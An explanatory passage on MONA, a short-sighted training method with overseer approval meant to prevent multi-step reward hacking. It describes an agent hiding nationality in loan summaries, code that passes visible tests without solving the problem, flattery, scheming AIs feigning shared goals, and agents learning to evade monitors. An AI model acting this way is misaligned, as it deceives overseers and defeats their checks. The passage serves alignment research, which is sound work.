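| How the overseer arrives at her approval | Strategies that can earn approval |
|---|---|
| She predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | Those she could carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Those whose usefulness she can see |
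| She relies on a better predictor, such as a prediction market | Those the predictor understands, including some she would reject |
| She finishes the task herself and scores the result | Also hacks that she completes without noticing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Also hacks that work in the simulation |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | All those that ordinary training would reinforce |

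They expect that approval based on predicting an action's usefulness, without watching what the agent does next, will often be the best choice, and the main experiments used it. A more capable predictor can recognise more good strategies, but it may not share the overseer's aims. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden information and correctly forecast a high reward, without telling the overseer that she would object to how the agent got it.

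### The argument for short-sighted training

The case for MONA rests on four premises:

1. Far-sighted training reinforces early steps for the rewards they lead to, even when an agent gets those rewards by a strategy its overseer would reject.
2. As agents become more capable, overseers will fail to recognise some of these strategies.
3. If training rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful it looks to the overseer, it does not reinforce the early steps of a strategy that makes no sense to her.
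4. The overseer can judge single steps well enough to reject bad ones and recognise useful ones.

If all four premises hold, MONA can train a useful agent without teaching it multi-step strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. The experiments support the premises about training, although the tasks were small and designed to make multi-step hacking possible. The premise that the overseer can judge single steps is harder to defend.

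The overseer may fail to notice a bad step. In the programming task, a model could also cheat in a single step by writing a program that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. MONA does not protect against this, or against chatbots that flatter their users. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect, and that designers should make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. But they acknowledge that a very capable agent might do unacceptable harm in one short step, and nobody knows how short the steps would then have to be.

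To reduce flattery, Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that overseers see a simulation of what follows from a chatbot's advice before they rate it. This makes it harder for pleasant but bad advice to earn a high rating. But it also makes the rating depend on outcomes, and that dependence allowed multi-step hacking to return in the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues, who discuss the proposal, prefer to keep approval based on foresight and use other methods against single-step hacks.

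The overseer may also fail to recognise a good step. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts, who later judged it brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it beforehand, so a MONA agent would have found it difficult or impossible to learn. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so there was no reason to give up such moves. Where the reward is unreliable, an overseer who doesn't understand a strategy can't tell whether it is brilliant or bad, so MONA excludes both.

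The same drawback arises in more ordinary work. If an agent sends an email, a trainer using ordinary reinforcement learning can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, but a trainer using MONA has to judge the email before seeing the reply. To train Baronio and colleagues' kernel-writing model with MONA, someone would have to recognise which failed first attempts were promising.

### Whether approval only moves the problem to the overseer

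Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo as a critic who questioned the value of short-sighted training in 2020. One argument against it is that approval and reward are interchangeable. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's rating of action a in state s. The designer can define a reward

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · the highest rating available in the next state.

This is the Bellman equation rearranged, so a far-sighted agent with these rewards has Q-values equal to M and prefers the same actions as a short-sighted agent with the ratings. Suppose the trainer in the corridor rates a move right from C as 0.9 and a move right from D as 1, with γ = 0.9. The equivalent reward is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for the move from C and 1 for the move from D into E, where the episode ends. These are the original rewards for reaching the goal. If both kinds of training make the same behaviour best, the short-sighted kind can't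 be safer in itself.

The equivalence holds only if the ratings are converted into rewards exactly. People make different mistakes when they give rewards than when they give ratings, and the mistakes have different effects. Suppose the robot starts on C, and the trainer mistakenly gives 1 for moving left from A, which leaves the robot where it is. If this is a reward and γ = 0.9, going to A and staying there is worth 8.1 from C, while going to E is worth 0.9, so a far-sighted robot goes to A to keep collecting the mistaken reward. If it is a rating, it affects a short-sighted agent only in the state where the trainer gave it. The robot on C therefore compares only the ratings for its two moves there, 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left, and walks to E.

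This protection disappears if the trainer makes the mistake while predicting the future. If she believes that staying on A is worth 1 at every step and bases her ratings on that belief, she will give 8.1 for moving left from C, and the short-sighted robot will go to A too. An overseer who rates steps by predicting their consequences makes the same calculation as a far-sighted agent, so her errors can spread in the same way.

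Critics can therefore argue that the overseer faces a dilemma. To train an agent that designs a machine, she has to foresee why a particular part will be useful months later. She won't be able to reward good complicated plans if she can't predict the agent's plans in that much detail, but if she can, she may also predict, and be swayed by, a misleading argument that the agent would make later. Defenders can reply that she would usually stop approving of a plan to mislead her once she recognised it.

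The dilemma is weaker when an undesired strategy needs more detailed foresight than a good one, as in the loan task. Anyone could see that a neutral summary was appropriate, but to approve a summary because it conveyed nationality, the overseer would have had to predict how a later reader would interpret its tone. When the useful plans are as intricate as the harmful ones, she would have to foresee how the useful plans succeed but not how the harmful ones do, and nobody has yet demonstrated such selective foresight.

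### Goals that reach beyond the rewarded step

The discount factor sets how far ahead rewards count during training, but it doesn't necessarily limit how far ahead the trained agent plans. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. An agent that earns approval for steps that will be useful later has to work out what will be useful, and it may come to value those later results for their own sake.

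Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines whether an AI system might pretend to share its trainers' goals during training to gain power later. A system would do this only if it had goals that extend beyond the training episode. Carlsmith argues that such goals become more likely when developers train a model to pursue long-term goals, whether through long episodes or through short episodes designed to produce long-term optimisation. This concern applies to MONA because its approval reward is meant to make a short-sighted learner act usefully over the long term.

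Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning itself creates. If other training gives a model a lasting character, they write, the model may pursue reward hacks that its rewards don't encourage. This limits what MONA can guarantee, but it doesn't justify adding a far-sighted incentive to hack.

Developers can also restore far-sighted incentives without noticing when they choose between trained agents. Suppose a developer trains 20 loan models with γ = 0, and one of them happens to convey nationality in its summaries. That model may average a reward of 0.8, while the others average 0.4. If she keeps the model with the highest total reward and trains the next 20 from it, she is selecting on the outcome of the whole episode. This favours the cooperation between steps that γ = 0 was meant to leave unrewarded.

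An automatic method that tunes γ to increase total reward could also weaken this protection, by moving γ away from 0. An overseer could weaken it too, by revising her approval after each round to favour the kinds of steps that had led to high rewards. To keep the protection, a developer has to apply the same restriction at every level, and choose between agents by approval or by tests that the agents can't influence.

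### When the protection is worth its cost

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. They advised developers to monitor their agents more closely and correct the rewards whenever they noticed reward hacking. This advice depends on people being able to notice the behaviour, correct the reward without breaking the agent, and replace the agent before it does serious harm. Farquhar and colleagues expected these conditions to fail as systems became more capable, so anyone applying their judgement to a later system needs to check each condition again.

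Even for the systems of early 2025, they made an exception for safety properties so important that a developer can't tolerate rare hidden failures and doesn't trust a monitor to catch them all. Using a monitor's warnings as penalties in far-sighted training can teach an agent to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. A MONA agent has less reason to learn this, because hiding something from a later check doesn't make the current step look more useful to the overseer.

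A developer who doesn't want to use MONA for a whole task can choose a horizon between one step and the full episode. For a coding agent, she might let rewards count across the steps of writing one function, which she can review, and rely on approval for anything that affects later functions or the tests they must pass. A longer horizon lets the agent discover more for itself but gives it more room for strategies she would reject.
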